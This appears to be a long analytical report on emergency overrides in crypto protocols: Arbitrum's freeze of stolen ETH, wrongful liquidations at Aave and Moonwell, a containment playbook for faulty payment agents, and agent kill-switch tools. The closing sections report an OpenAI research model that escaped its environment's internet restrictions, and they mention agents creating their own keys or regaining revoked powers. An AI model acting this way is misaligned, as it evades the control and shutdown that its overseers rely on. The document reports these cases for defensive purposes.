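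Arbitrum runs on top of Ethereum and receives some of its instructions through a contract there called the Inbox. Its token holders elect a Security Council of 12, and any nine members can replace core contracts immediately. According to Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council used this power to move ETH held by a thief to a holding address. In one indivisible operation, the council gave the Inbox a function that could impersonate the sender of a transaction, used the function to transfer the ETH, and restored the original contract. Only a further governance decision could release the money.

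The notice dates the freeze to 11:26 p.m. Eastern time on 21 April, but The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* gives the same time on 20 April. The earlier date must be right, because Arbitrum announced the freeze that Monday night. The freeze therefore came almost 58 hours after the theft, whereas Kelp took 46 minutes to pause its own contracts. One council member described "countless hours of debates", and the money was still there to freeze only because the thief had left it on Arbitrum. According to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit*, Arbitrum said that law enforcement had given it information about the thief's identity.

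Most of those who replied to the notice on Arbitrum's forum approved of the rescue but disagreed about what it meant. One called the council a feature "WE ALL KNOW ABOUT". Travers Smith suspects that many users didn't know, which would weaken any claim that they had consented. Another praised the council for acting within a narrow scope. Robby Greenfield of Tokedex objected that the council had shown it could impersonate any address that uses Arbitrum's contracts on Ethereum, and that nothing confined this ability to stolen money. Greenfield is right. The council's power was close to unlimited, even though it used that power narrowly. Others, one of whom wrote that "Governance shouldn’t rely on luck", complained that Arbitrum had published no criteria for such an action and no rule on who could request one.

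### Who can make demands of the council

The freeze soon led to a rival claim on the ETH. On 1 May, a federal court in New York barred Arbitrum's token-holder organisation, ArbitrumDAO, from moving it, according to Unchained. The plaintiffs were families with more than $877 million in unpaid terrorism judgments against North Korea. They argued that the ETH was North Korean property because North Korean hackers had stolen it. While the ETH was at the thief's address, the families had no one to serve with an order.

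ForkLog reports that ArbitrumDAO was classified in the case as a general partnership, whose partners can each be personally liable for its debts. A proposal to send the money to Kelp's victims had more than 99% support at the time, but Lee's *Arbitrum DAO's Bid to Return $71.1 Million in Frozen Kelp Hack Funds* describes worries about participants' personal liability. The court later allowed a vote on moving the ETH to Aave, which promised to comply with its obligations while the case continued, according to The Defiant's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*. So the legal objection was well founded, although it applied to those who could release the money as well as those who had frozen it.

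Critics had also warned about setting a precedent, and the council used the same power again six months later. At 00:08 UTC on 30 October 2026, within about a day of a large theft from the exchange Binance, it froze another 8,426 ETH and 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's own token. *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026) valued the total at $30 million. A court in Abu Dhabi then issued orders against several holders of frozen assets, whom nobody accused of wrongdoing (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi court grants Binance $6.5-billion freezing order to recover stolen assets*, 2026).

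This time the council members wanted protection. According to Coin Insider's *Arbitrum DAO Vote Could Return 8,426 ETH and 74.56 Million ARB*, Binance's proposal for getting the assets back includes an uncapped indemnity with no expiry date for the council, the Arbitrum Foundation and the developer Offchain Labs. The vote passed its quorum of 150 million ARB, with 160.6 million in favour, CoinLab reports in *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026).

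A large exchange can afford such a promise, but someone whose agent has sent $20,000 to the wrong address can't, and nine council members are unlikely to convene over that amount. Network-level override has so far been used to remedy very large, well-publicised thefts, so the owner of a faulty agent has little reason to expect it.

### Limits on the people who hold the power

Of the several compromises developers have devised between unlimited override and none, the most useful is a narrow scope enforced by code. This leaves little power for a guardian to abuse or a thief to exploit. But a pause still locks up the money of people who never agreed to it. Guardians also still face some legal risk, since a court can order them to pause or blame them for failing to.

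An expiry date stops an emergency power from quietly becoming permanent. It suits new code, which is most likely to contain undiscovered flaws, but flaws can surface much later, as Balancer's did, when its old pools could no longer be paused. In May 2026, Arbitrum's council had to repair the contract that enforces governance delays. The contract contained a function that could give up the right to submit proposals, according to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (24 May 2026). If the council's power had already expired, the repair would have had to go through the faulty contract.

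Requiring several independent keyholders to act together protects against theft and against one rogue member. Suppose each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others. If any one of four keys is enough, the chance that a thief obtains the power is about 18.5%. If nine of 12 keys are needed, the chance is less than one in two billion. The second figure is unrealistic because the keys aren't independent in practice. The signers may use the same software, as at Bybit, or trust the same impostor, as at Drift. They may also all live in one court's jurisdiction.

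A high threshold also slows the response. If each member has a 70% chance of responding within ten minutes, as assumed earlier for guardians, the chance that at least nine of 12 respond in that time is only 49%. Such a threshold therefore suits decisions to move money better than urgent pauses.

Public logs make misuse easier to detect and let outsiders check how well the power works. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025), the council's notice of 13 October 2025, shows that the council completed an urgent software upgrade two hours and seven minutes after the foundation alerted it. The May 2026 repair took more than 66 hours. The Kelp notice, however, omits when the council first heard of the theft and what criteria it applied. Logs are also published after the event, so they can deter abuse by people who care about their reputation but cannot stop a thief with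 stolen keys.

The remaining compromise, a right to leave before a change takes effect, comes closest to answering the objection from consent. If a protocol announces a new rule and waits two weeks, anyone who dislikes it can withdraw first. The delay has to be longer than a withdrawal takes, which is about a week through Arbitrum's own bridge to Ethereum. Borrowers also need time to raise the money to repay their loans. But an emergency freeze can't offer this right, because the thief would leave too. Travers Smith notes that Arbitrum's users had no notice of the April action beyond what they could see on the blockchain as it happened.

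The operator of an agent that manages customers' money could separate the power to stop the agent from the power to change it. The operator could stop the agent immediately, but any change to its code, instructions or permitted recipients would take effect only after a delay in which customers could withdraw. The operator could then halt a run of bad trades without being able to redirect the deposits. As with a protocol's pause, the stop should leave withdrawals and loan repayments open.

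## Erroneous liquidations at Aave and Moonwell

Sui's validators and Arbitrum's council used their powers against thieves, but no one had broken into the two lending protocols that wrongly liquidated borrowers in February and March 2026. Both protocols had mispriced a form of staked ETH, and liquidation programs acted on the wrong price within the same block. At Aave, an automated risk agent had changed a setting without human review. At Moonwell, people had reviewed a change and voted for it, and undoing it required another vote and a compulsory wait.

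### How Aave's price cap works

Aave accepts a token called wstETH as collateral. It represents ETH that its owners have staked through Lido, and because staking rewards build up inside it, each wstETH is worth slightly more ETH every day. On 10 March 2026 the rate was about 1.2289. (Strictly, this is the rate against stETH, Lido's basic token, which Aave's price calculation treats as equal to ETH.)

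An attacker who pushed this rate up artificially could borrow against value that didn't exist. The development firm BGD Labs therefore built Aave a price cap called CAPO, short for Correlated Asset Price Oracle, which limits how fast the rate can rise. LlamaRisk, a risk assessor partly funded by Aave's token holders, gives the formula in LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026):

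cap = reference rate + permitted growth per second × seconds since the reference time

Aave then values wstETH at the market rate or the cap, whichever is lower.

The cap is calculated from both the reference rate and its timestamp, so the two must match. Suppose the rate was 1.2282 a week ago and may grow by about 9% a year, roughly the allowance that Aave's published figures imply. The week's allowed growth is then 0.0021, which puts the cap at 1.2303, just above the market rate.

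If nobody updates the pair, the allowance keeps growing and the cap rises with it. In March 2026 the stored reference for wstETH was 1.1572 and more than a year old. One year of growth at 9% puts the cap at about 1.26, which would let an attacker inflate the rate by 2.6% before the cap took effect. *Risk Agents maintenance proposal*, which Aave's token holders approved, cites this rise as the reason for handing the updates to an automated agent.

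### The agent's first update

Chaos Labs and BGD Labs' *[ARFC] Chaos Risk Agents* describes how such an agent works. Chaos Labs, a risk-management company, ran software outside the blockchain that calculated and published recommended new settings. A contract called the Agent Hub picked up each recommendation and checked it against general rules, such as a minimum delay between updates. A smaller agent contract then checked the settings against permitted ranges and applied them to Aave. This risk agent follows fixed rules, and its design does not involve a language model.

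The maintenance proposal let the agent adjust the caps of 14 tokens. It could change a reference rate by at most 3% every three days, and the permitted growth rate by at most a tenth of its value in the same period. The proposal lists no limit for the timestamp.

The authorisation took effect on the morning of 10 March, and the agent made its first update about two hours later. According to Rekt's *Aave*, the Agent Hub executed the recommendation one block after Chaos Labs published it, and no person reviewed it. The update went wrong as follows:

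1. Chaos Labs' software looked up the market rate of a week earlier, which was 1.2282. Moving the reference there from 1.1572 meant a rise of 6.1%.
2. The contract allowed only 3%, so the software submitted the highest permitted value, 1.1572 × 1.03 = 1.1919.
3. It also submitted a new timestamp, and with no comparable limit on it, the timestamp moved all the way to a week earlier.
4. The contract added one week's growth, about 0.0020, to 1.1919. The cap came out near 1.1939.
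5. Since the market rate was 1.2289, Aave switched to the cap and valued wstETH 2.85% too low.

With a reference rate of 1.1919, the timestamp needed to be much older, at least 18 weeks old, for a cap rising by 0.0020 a week to reach the market rate.

A safety limit therefore helped cause the error. It was meant to stop someone with stolen access from raising the cap quickly, and every number the agent submitted was within it. But the limit applied to one input and not to the resulting cap, which fell by about 5% in a single step. The limit would also have slowed the agent's correction. The next permitted rise, three days later, would have raised the reference to 1.2277 and put the cap barely above the market rate.

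This suggests that limits in code are not enough. A spending cap works because it directly limits the amount that can be lost. But a lending protocol's settings interact, so limiting each one separately can still allow a harmful combination, and sometimes forces one.

### Two minutes of liquidations

The affected borrowers were using E-Mode (efficiency mode), which lets people borrow more when the prices of their collateral and debt tend to move together. They had deposited wstETH and owed WETH, which is ETH in token form. If the price of ETH halves, the collateral and the debt both lose half their value, so a health factor of 1.02 is less risky than on an ordinary loan. The main danger is a fall in the exchange rate between the two tokens, which normally only rises. The false 2.85% fall made every such loan with a health factor below about 1.03 eligible for liquidation.

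The positions were, as Aave's founder Stani Kulechov said, "already close to their liquidation thresholds", but LlamaRisk found that every liquidated borrower had a health factor above 1 a block earlier.

The first liquidations occurred in the same block as the update. A trader had seen the agent's transaction waiting in the public mempool and profited from the liquidations it allowed. LlamaRisk counts 47 liquidations, all within about two minutes. *Post-Mortem*, Chaos Labs' report on Aave's forum, puts the total liquidated at roughly 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts, so some accounts were liquidated more than once.

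LlamaRisk calculates that the borrowers in the 34 accounts lost $1.03 million, or $3.87 for every $100 of debt repaid. Of that $3.87, $1 was the liquidator's normal bonus in E-Mode, and the other $2.87 was lost because liquidators got the collateral too cheaply. Chaos Labs arrived at about 499 ETH, also $1.03 million at that day's price. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) put the accounts' combined loss at $26 million, but that is the amount of debt involved. Liquidators took collateral worth $27.6 million and repaid $26.6 million of the borrowers' debt. Lenders lost nothing, and Aave agreed to reimburse the borrowers.

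LlamaRisk, Rekt and Live Bitcoin News put the faulty update at 11:46 UTC, while an account published by the exchange MEXC puts it at 12:47. The block numbers rule out the later time. The repair came 1,229 blocks after the update (block 24,628,089 versus 24,626,860), which takes 4 hours and 6 minutes at 12 seconds per block. The repair landed at 15:53:59, so the update can't have been later than 11:49, and a few skipped blocks would account for the remaining minutes. The 12:47 figure may be in Central European Time, which is an hour ahead of UTC in March.

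LlamaRisk noticed the liquidations within minutes and alerted Aave's other service providers. By 13:13, Chaos Labs had paused all automatic updates from its risk software. Chaos Labs and BGD Labs then corrected the price manually using Risk Steward, a power to make limited changes to settings without a vote. Meanwhile, Aave's stewards cut the borrow cap for wstETH to one token to prevent borrowing at the false price.

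All 47 liquidations were over by 11:48, so an emergency team that took ten minutes instead of four hours would have prevented none of them. An automatic monitor might have saved some borrowers by stopping liquidations in the next block, but not those whose collateral was liquidated in the first block. Protecting everyone would have required a check before the update or inside the same transaction.

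### Chaos Labs and LlamaRisk disagree

In the forum thread under its *Post-Mortem*, Chaos Labs accepted responsibility as the software's operator but called the failure a narrow edge case. It said the cap had worked for about two years without a false alarm. The 3% limit had to suit every token the system covered, including some whose rates grow much faster than wstETH's. The wstETH rate changes by only 0.06% to 0.08% a week, so a routine update would never come close to the limit. The agent reached it only because the stored reference was so old.

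The arithmetic is right, but "edge case" understates how foreseeable the problem was. Aave had introduced the agent because references had gone stale, so anyone preparing its first update should have expected to find an old one. Rekt also relays a claim by a commentator known as YAM that Chaos Labs' software had produced a similar mismatch about a month earlier, before the agent was connected to Aave. The claim rests on an anonymous author's summary. If it is true, someone who compared the software's recommendations with market rates during that month would have found the fault before it caused any liquidations.

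LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem*, a reply in the same thread, attributes the error to Chaos Labs' software. The contract's 3% limit was fixed and public, so the software should have produced settings that made sense under it. The same inputs would also have caused the same error every time, so a simulation that compared the new cap with the market rate would have exposed it before anyone sent a transaction. Chaos Labs has in effect conceded this by planning to extend its simulations to stale settings, calculate a timestamp that matches the rate it is allowed to submit, and block any update that would put the cap below the current rate plus some room for growth.

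LlamaRisk wants more than simulation. It asked for:

- a required signature of its own on changes made through the Risk Steward role, so that nobody could apply important ones without an independent check;
- a public worst-case review before Aave approves any new agent, showing what happens if the agent submits the most extreme update its limits permit;
- a similar review of the agents already running;
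- private access to the tests that Chaos Labs runs on its agents.

Of these measures, a worst-case review would probably have taken the least effort for its benefit. The reviewer doesn't need to see the agent's code or guess how it might fail. Under the limits in the maintenance proposal, an agent could have left the reference at 1.1572 and changed only the timestamp, to a week before the update. The cap would then have been about 1.159, nearly 6% below the market and twice the actual error. Anyone who worked through this case on paper would have seen that the timestamp needed a limit too.

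LlamaRisk isn't neutral, since it was asking for more authority and criticising another company that Aave paid for risk advice. It had also supported the general design of the risk agents in November 2025, after private discussions with Chaos Labs. But it had other grounds for concern. LlamaRisk's *Retro* examines a different Chaos Labs system, which is supposed to raise interest rates when borrowers have taken nearly all of a token that lenders supplied. In February 2026, WETH loans reached 99.85% of the supply, and the system first lowered the setting it should have raised. The setting then stayed below its published minimum for more than 125 hours. LlamaRisk could see this on the blockchain but could not inspect the software that caused it. Two departures from expected behaviour within weeks make it harder to treat the March incident as isolated, although LlamaRisk is the only source for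 the February one.

### Would a second signature have helped?

Whether a human signer would have stopped the update depends on what the request showed. Raising the reference rate from 1.1572 to 1.1919 looks cautious, because the new value is within the limit and below the market rate, so a busy signer might well have approved it. Hardly anyone would have approved it if the request had shown the resulting cap, 1.1939, beside the market rate, 1.2289. Software can make the same comparison, and fatigue doesn't affect it.

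The better argument for a co-signer is that it could check updates independently. Chaos Labs wrote the software that produced the faulty update, and it would also write the simulation that checks updates. If its engineers had misunderstood the contract, both programs might have contained the same error. A co-signer that ran its own simulation and could refuse to sign could catch such an error. Relying on Chaos Labs' simulation would repeat the weakness at Bybit, where all three signers trusted the same web page.

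Aave had time for human approval, despite the usual objection that it is too slow. The protocol had left the wstETH reference unchanged for more than a year without losing money, and the market rate moves about 0.07% a week, so waiting a day for a signature would have cost almost nothing. Suppose a review costs $200 of someone's time and a faulty update costs borrowers $1.03 million. By the earlier formula, a reviewer who catches 90% of faults is worth paying if more than about one update in 4,600 is faulty. Even a reviewer who catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, is worth paying if more than about one in 700 is faulty. Nobody knows the true rate, but it is surely higher for an agent's first update than for its hundredth.

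The agent that adjusts interest rates has to respond to sudden shortages, so waiting a day could defeat its purpose. Aave could require a second signature for changes to price caps and liquidation thresholds, but let interest rates change automatically within limits.

### A breaker on the price cap

One forum participant suggested a circuit breaker that would pause liquidations whenever the reported price dropped abnormally. Chaos Labs replied that this could defeat the purpose of the cap. If an attacker inflates the market rate of wstETH, the cap has to stay below that rate so that Aave doesn't use it. A breaker that treated every gap between the cap and the market rate as a malfunction would therefore trigger during the attacks the cap is meant to stop.

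This is a good objection to a crude breaker, but the two situations look different on the blockchain. In an attack, the market rate jumps while the cap stays the same. On 10 March, the market rate was steady and the cap fell because of a settings change in the same block. A contract could therefore reject any update that would by itself lower the price Aave was using a moment earlier. The cap would still protect against a jump in the market rate.

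The rule would sometimes reject a good update. For example, if an attacker had slightly inflated the rate within a cap that had grown too loose, tightening the cap should lower the price. The contract could send such an update to a person instead of applying it automatically. Chaos Labs said it was discussing on-chain safeguards of this general kind with BGD Labs.

Both companies have since left Aave. BGD Labs had announced before the incident that it would leave when its contract ended on 1 April. Chaos Labs later ended its work for Aave, according to Value The Markets' *Chaos Labs Ends Partnership with Aave Amidst Risk Management Disagreements*. LlamaRisk had argued that the departures already announced in March made outside checks more important, because Aave would have to replace some of the people who sign manual changes anyway.

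### Moonwell, 15 February 2026

Moonwell runs on the Ethereum layers Base and Optimism. It accepts cbETH, Coinbase's version of staked ETH. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ETH in February 2026, and finding its price in dollars takes one multiplication:

1.12 ETH per cbETH × about $1,960 per ETH ≈ $2,200

At 18:01 UTC on 15 February, Moonwell executed MIP-X43, a proposal that changed how its markets received prices from the oracle provider Chainlink. Rekt's *Moonwell* explains that the new configuration left out the multiplication, so the protocol treated the ratio of 1.12 as a price of $1.12. The fault was in code and configuration that people had deployed with an AI's help, and no agent was operating the protocol.

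Each liquidation at Aave had repaid nearly as much debt as it took in collateral, but at Moonwell a liquidator could take a whole cbETH by repaying about a dollar of debt. Liquidators took 1,096 cbETH, which *Moonwell's $1.12 nightmare* (CoinDesk) values at $2.44 million, and at the false price they needed to repay only about $1,200. The borrowers lost their collateral but still owed almost as much as before. Few people will repay a loan when they have no collateral left to reclaim, so these loans became bad debt, which the protocol cannot expect to recover.

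Other users exploited the error by depositing a small amount of another asset and borrowing cbETH as if it were worth $1.12. Of the $1.78 million of bad debt that Rekt lists across eleven assets, $1.03 million is in cbETH. People who use cbETH as collateral rarely borrow it too, so most of that sum probably comes from these borrowers. The $1.03 million is about 470 cbETH, which required well under $1,000 of collateral at the false price.

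Anthias Labs, which manages Moonwell's risk settings, noticed the error and cut the borrow cap to 0.01 cbETH within about four minutes. This closed the second route, though most of the damage there may already have happened, and it did not help existing borrowers. Liquidations continued while Moonwell went through the vote and timelock required to correct the price. Together these took five days, and nobody had the power to skip them.

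Moonwell's compensation plan shows the effect of the wait. The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026) reports that about 181 borrowers lost roughly $2.68 million net from liquidations up to 18 February, three days after the borrow cap. This figure shouldn't be added to the $1.78 million of bad debt. A borrower who lost $2,200 of collateral but never repaid a $1,500 loan is only $700 worse off, and someone else bears the $1,500 loss.

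### When a timelock blocks the repair

A timelock applies to every change, so it delays a repair for as long as it delays an attack. At Moonwell, people had several days to find the error during the vote and the wait before MIP-X43 took effect, but they missed it. The same procedure then delayed the fix after everyone could see the error.

Aave corrected its price in about four hours because the Risk Stewards could act without a vote. But the same ability to change settings without a vote had allowed the agent's faulty update, since Aave had built risk agents as an automated version of the stewards.

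A protocol can separate the two by delaying new settings but allowing old ones to be restored quickly. For example, Moonwell could let a guardian restore the previous price source for one week after any change to it. A thief who stole the guardian's key could then only bring back a setting that voters had already accepted. With that power, Anthias Labs might have ended the liquidations within minutes of spotting the error.

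Restoring an old setting isn't always safe. Moonwell may have replaced a price source because it was faulty or about to shut down, and a thief could deliberately restore it. Voters should therefore be able to mark a change as irreversible when they approve it.

If a repair needs a vote, the protocol can suspend liquidations of the affected asset until the vote ends, though this puts lenders at some risk. A token with 70% volatility typically moves about 8% in five days, by the earlier formula for price moves. A fall that large would leave some loans short of collateral, but the false price had already wiped out whole positions.

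### What part did the AI play?

The commit (recorded code change) behind MIP-X43 included the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 4.6", which names an Anthropic language model. Pashov, a security auditor, publicly pointed this out, and the story spread as a failure of "vibe coding", in which people let a model write software and barely read the result. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) is an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor. Its text is partly AI-generated, and the OECD warns that it doesn't represent its official views.

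Rekt says "The AI made the error", but its own list of Claude's contributions doesn't support that. It lists small defensive improvements, such as handling a failed call to an oracle and removing an unused import. One was a test that the price is greater than zero, which $1.12 passes. Nothing on the list shows that Claude wrote the configuration that left out the dollar price. The record does show that Claude worked on the change and didn't point out the error.

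No one else caught the misconfiguration either. GitHub's automated reviewer, Copilot, examined all four changed files and left four comments. A human reviewer approved the code, and 99.1% of the votes cast were in favour. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, the auditor who had blamed Claude later conceded that a senior developer could have made the same mistake, and faulted Moonwell's testing instead.

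The developer Mikko Ohtamaa took the same view. He gave the code to Claude afterwards and asked which oracle address was wrong and why. This is weak evidence of what an ordinary review would find, because he had told Claude that there was an error and roughly where to look. More usefully, he observed that Moonwell had automated tests, but neither the tests nor the live contracts checked whether a price was plausible.

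Patrick Collins of the security firm Cyfrin thinks AI makes such errors more likely to get through review, because it is good at convincing people that their code is good. That may be true, since reviewers can check code less closely when it is neat and has careful error handling. But Moonwell had a similar failure three months earlier, in November 2025, when its oracle priced one unit of another staked-ETH token at about 1.65 million ETH, leaving $3.7 million of bad debt. A plausibility check would have stopped both errors, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

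The Moonwell incident also shows that requiring people to approve changes in advance can miss errors. The proposal went through review, a vote and a waiting period, but reviewers and voters judged it by its code and stated purpose. If the voting page had shown the price of cbETH before and after the change ($2,200 and $1.12), a single attentive voter could have spotted the error and reported it.

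### Vesu, and which delays helped

On 4 September 2026, Vesu, a lending protocol on the Starknet network, suffered wrongful liquidations without any change to its settings. Whale Alert's *Vesu says faulty Pragma oracle caused $3 million in abnormal liquidations* (2026) reports that the oracle provider Pragma briefly supplied false prices, and liquidators closed 47 loans backed by about $3 million of collateral. The article relies on Vesu's own statement and mentions no AI agent or AI-written code. Vesu said its contracts had worked as intended.

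Co-signers and timelocks don't help against this kind of error, because a lending protocol needs new prices within seconds and a price delayed a day for approval would itself be dangerous. The contract has to check each price as it arrives, for instance by comparing it with a second source and suspending liquidations if the two are far apart.

| | Delay before the error took effect | Delay before the repair | Check that would have worked |
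|---|---|---|---|
| Aave | One block, too short to help | About 4 hours, but the liquidations ended within 2 minutes | Compare the new cap with the market rate |
| Moonwell | A vote and a timelock, which didn't help because nobody tested the price | Five days, which hurt because liquidations continued | Reject a price 99.9% below the previous one |
| Vesu | None, since prices have to take effect at once | Unknown; the false prices were brief | Compare the price with a second source |

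Aave's one other delay, a three-day wait between increases in the reference rate, helped cause the error. Delays prevented no losses in the three cases, but they may have done so elsewhere, since a change that someone caught in time wouldn't appear in a list of incidents. The cases do suggest that a waiting period needs a test to go with it. If the Agent Hub had held the update for an hour, LlamaRisk would have had time to object. But LlamaRisk noticed the liquidations that day, not the new settings, so it would have needed software that simulated each pending update during the hour.

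### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Simulation would have caught these two errors, but failures in live use are too rare to show how it compares with a second signature or a delay across all the errors an agent might make. Rekt says that Chaos Labs' risk software had delivered over 1,200 batches of updates to Aave without an incident before March. One failure in 1,200 batches is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about one in 200 to one in 47,000. Aave could therefore adopt any of the three protections and see no failure for years, even if the protection didn't work.

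Aave could get an answer much sooner by planting errors in copies of past updates and running them on a test version of the protocol. Some errors should resemble those at Aave and Moonwell, such as mismatched pairs and missing multiplications, and others should be ones that no simple comparison can catch. For example, an agent might set too generous a liquidation threshold for a token with few buyers. The simulation would show no liquidations on the day of the change, but the loss would come months later in a crash.

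For each protection, the test should record the share of faults it stopped, the share of good updates it blocked, and the time it added. For co-signing, the most important measure is the share of faults the signers catch after the simulation has missed them. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught only about 5% of the dangerous commands that the automatic reviewer had let through. A required signature would add little except delay if specialists at LlamaRisk did no better, but it would easily justify a day's wait on a price cap if they caught half. The signers shouldn't know which updates contain faults. Some should use their own simulation and others Chaos Labs', to test whether independence matters as much as LlamaRisk believes.

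To help show whether delays are worthwhile, protocols could publish two lists. The first would include every change that someone withdrew or corrected during a waiting period, what the fault was, and who found it. The second would include every repair that a timelock held up and the losses caused by the wait. Moonwell's five-day wait would go on this list. If the first list were nearly empty, protocols would have good reason to put less effort into waiting and more into testing.

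## Stopping a faulty agent, step by step

Testing won't catch every fault, so the first stage of response is containment, which means stopping the loss from growing. At Aave there was almost nothing left to contain after two minutes. But an agent that has paid the wrong supplier once may do it again with the next invoice, and a hijacked agent will probably continue until someone stops it or the account is empty.

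### The order of containment

Suppose the company's invoice-paying agent has started sending money to a fraudster. The people responding should take away its powers in roughly this order:

1. Block the signing authority. If a custodian signs for the agent, they suspend the wallet there. If the agent is one of several signers, the others stop signing. Otherwise the agent could undo each later step as fast as they take it.
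2. Revoke session keys. Someone may have copied a key, so the account itself has to stop accepting it.
3. Replace unconfirmed transactions. The agent may have signed some that are still waiting, and the next Ethereum block is at most 12 seconds away.
4. Cancel queued actions, such as transactions in a veto queue, scheduled payments and open orders on an exchange. Many of these won't execute for hours.
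5. Revoke token approvals. They have no deadline, but each one leaves a way into the account.
6. Move the remaining funds to a clean account, with a key that has never been on the agent's machines.
7. Stop the model and its other copies.
8. Preserve the logs.

No person can finish the first two steps within 12 seconds, so a company should prepare the first three as one program that a responder starts with a single command. Two people can share the remaining steps and do them at human speed.

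Suspending a wallet at a custodian takes effect without waiting for a block, but it stops only requests that go through the custodian. A copied session key works from any computer until the owner revokes it on every blockchain where it is registered.

Responders should block the agent's access to a key without deleting the key. On a plain Ethereum account, only the same key can sign the replacement transactions in step three or the transfer in step six, so a company that deletes its only copy loses control of the account.

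Suppose a payment to the fraudster, with sequence number 42, is waiting with a maximum fee of 20 gwei (billionths of an ETH) per unit of computation. To cancel it, the owner signs another transaction with the same number that sends zero ETH to their own address. Ethereum software usually ignores a replacement unless it raises the fee by at least 10%, here to 22 gwei. A simple transfer uses 21,000 units, so with ETH at $2,500 this costs at most about $1.16. At that price, it makes sense to offer several times the minimum. If numbers 43 and 44 are bad too, each needs its own replacement, because cancelling 42 doesn't affect them.

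The agent may also have signed transactions that it never sent. An ordinary Ethereum transaction has no expiry date, so anyone with a copy can send it a month later if the account hasn't used that transaction number. The signing records show the highest number the agent reached, and the owner can use up every number to that point with harmless transactions. On Solana, an ordinary unsent transaction expires by itself. If it uses a durable nonce, the owner has to advance the nonce, which invalidates everything the agent signed with the old one. Revoking a smart account's session key usually blocks waiting transactions too, because the account checks the key when it executes them.

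Revoking token approvals takes longer because there can be so many. An agent that works on four blockchains and has granted six approvals on each leaves 24 to revoke. A smart account can revoke all its approvals on one blockchain in a single transaction, but a plain account generally needs a separate transaction for each. Responders should start with the approvals that expose the most money to the least familiar contracts.

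A lone responder can usually wait to stop the model until the agent can no longer sign transactions, since an agent that can't sign anything can't spend. If a second person is free, they can stop the model first. Whoever does it has to find every copy, including any standby that starts automatically when the first one fails. It also makes sense to look for new addresses, since Cobo describes an agent that created its own key to complete a Polymarket purchase.

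Responders save the logs last because the delay doesn't let any money leave the account. However, many hosting systems delete a program's temporary files when it stops, so someone should copy the files listed in the playbook before shutting anything down.

### When the order should change

If the key to a plain account has leaked, the first step is to move the funds, because nobody can revoke the key and suspending the agent doesn't stop the thief. The owner may be unable to pay the network fee, since thieves run programs that take any ETH almost as soon as it reaches a compromised address. One way around this is to submit the fee money and the transfer together through a private service that sends them directly to the firms that assemble blocks, so that both land in the same block. With a smart account, the owner can instead replace the leaked key, if the thief hasn't already done so.

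When a thief is taking money through a token approval, blocking the agent does not stop the theft, because the thief's contract needs no further signature. The owner can revoke the approval or move the tokens to another wallet. If several approvals look suspicious, moving the tokens is quicker, because one transfer empties the balance that all of them could draw on. The approvals still apply to any tokens that arrive later, so the owner has to revoke them eventually and give customers a new address.

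If an agent can restore its own powers, there is reason to stop the model immediately. An agent that can read its owner's email might obtain the code that Circle sends to confirm a change of limits, and an agent with administrator rights on a server could issue itself a new key.

A risk agent usually has no funds to move and no token approvals to revoke. Those who govern the protocol should withdraw the agent's permission to change settings, then suspend liquidations or restore the last good setting, whichever they can do sooner.

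### What a model shutdown can't reach

In the autumn of 2026, several companies introduced tools for stopping or restricting agents. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system the company built for its own research. In September, one of OpenAI's research models had got around the internet restrictions in its training environment and reached an outside chatbot. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, monitoring software detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left people unsure whether it was supposed to stop. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

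*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how Control Room cuts off a research job's access to its model. Each job receives an ID, and whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the ID is still valid. Once a monitoring system has ended the job, Control Room refuses all further requests from it, regardless of what the job's own code does. If Control Room breaks down, every job loses access to its model.

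OpenAI says a stop takes effect within 35 seconds and that it is trying to reduce the delay to zero. In 35 seconds Ethereum adds about three blocks and Solana, at its current 200 milliseconds per block, about 175, so an agent with a wallet could still make many payments. Deciding to stop can take much longer. OpenAI gives its teams 30 minutes to clear a flag before it expects them to pause a run. That may be reasonable for research, but when an agent is sending money to a stranger, the default should be to suspend the wallet before investigating.

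On 3 November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike announced an AI Kill Switch for businesses that run many agents. An administrator can terminate an agent, prevent it from restarting on chosen machines and cut off its access to the business's network, and the software records each action. For now, termination works only at a gateway, but CrowdStrike says it will "soon" work on the machine where the agent runs. The kill switch is part of Falcon Guardian, which CrowdStrike (2026) introduced with the gateway two months earlier.

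Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, says in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that stopping an agent is easier than knowing in time which one to stop. OpenAI's September incident partly supports him. The monitoring worked, but nobody acted on the alert for hours. Companies can prepare by keeping a list of which agent uses which wallet, so a responder who sees a bad payment can find the agent that made it.

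Microsoft's Dynamic Permissions instead gives an agent only the authority that an approved task requires, and that authority can shrink during the task or expire when it ends. *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) presented it on 19 October, and *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works* (Bradley, 2026) still described a preview version on 17 November. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray from the job* (2026) adds that an agent can't obtain powers its user lacks and that higher-impact actions can require human approval.

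| Tool | What it can stop | What remains beyond its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Control Room | Model output for OpenAI's research jobs | OpenAI's commercial models, which have other shutdown systems, and other companies' models |
| AI Kill Switch | Agents that run through the gateway, and their access to the company's network | Copies on machines outside the company's control, and keys that someone has copied |
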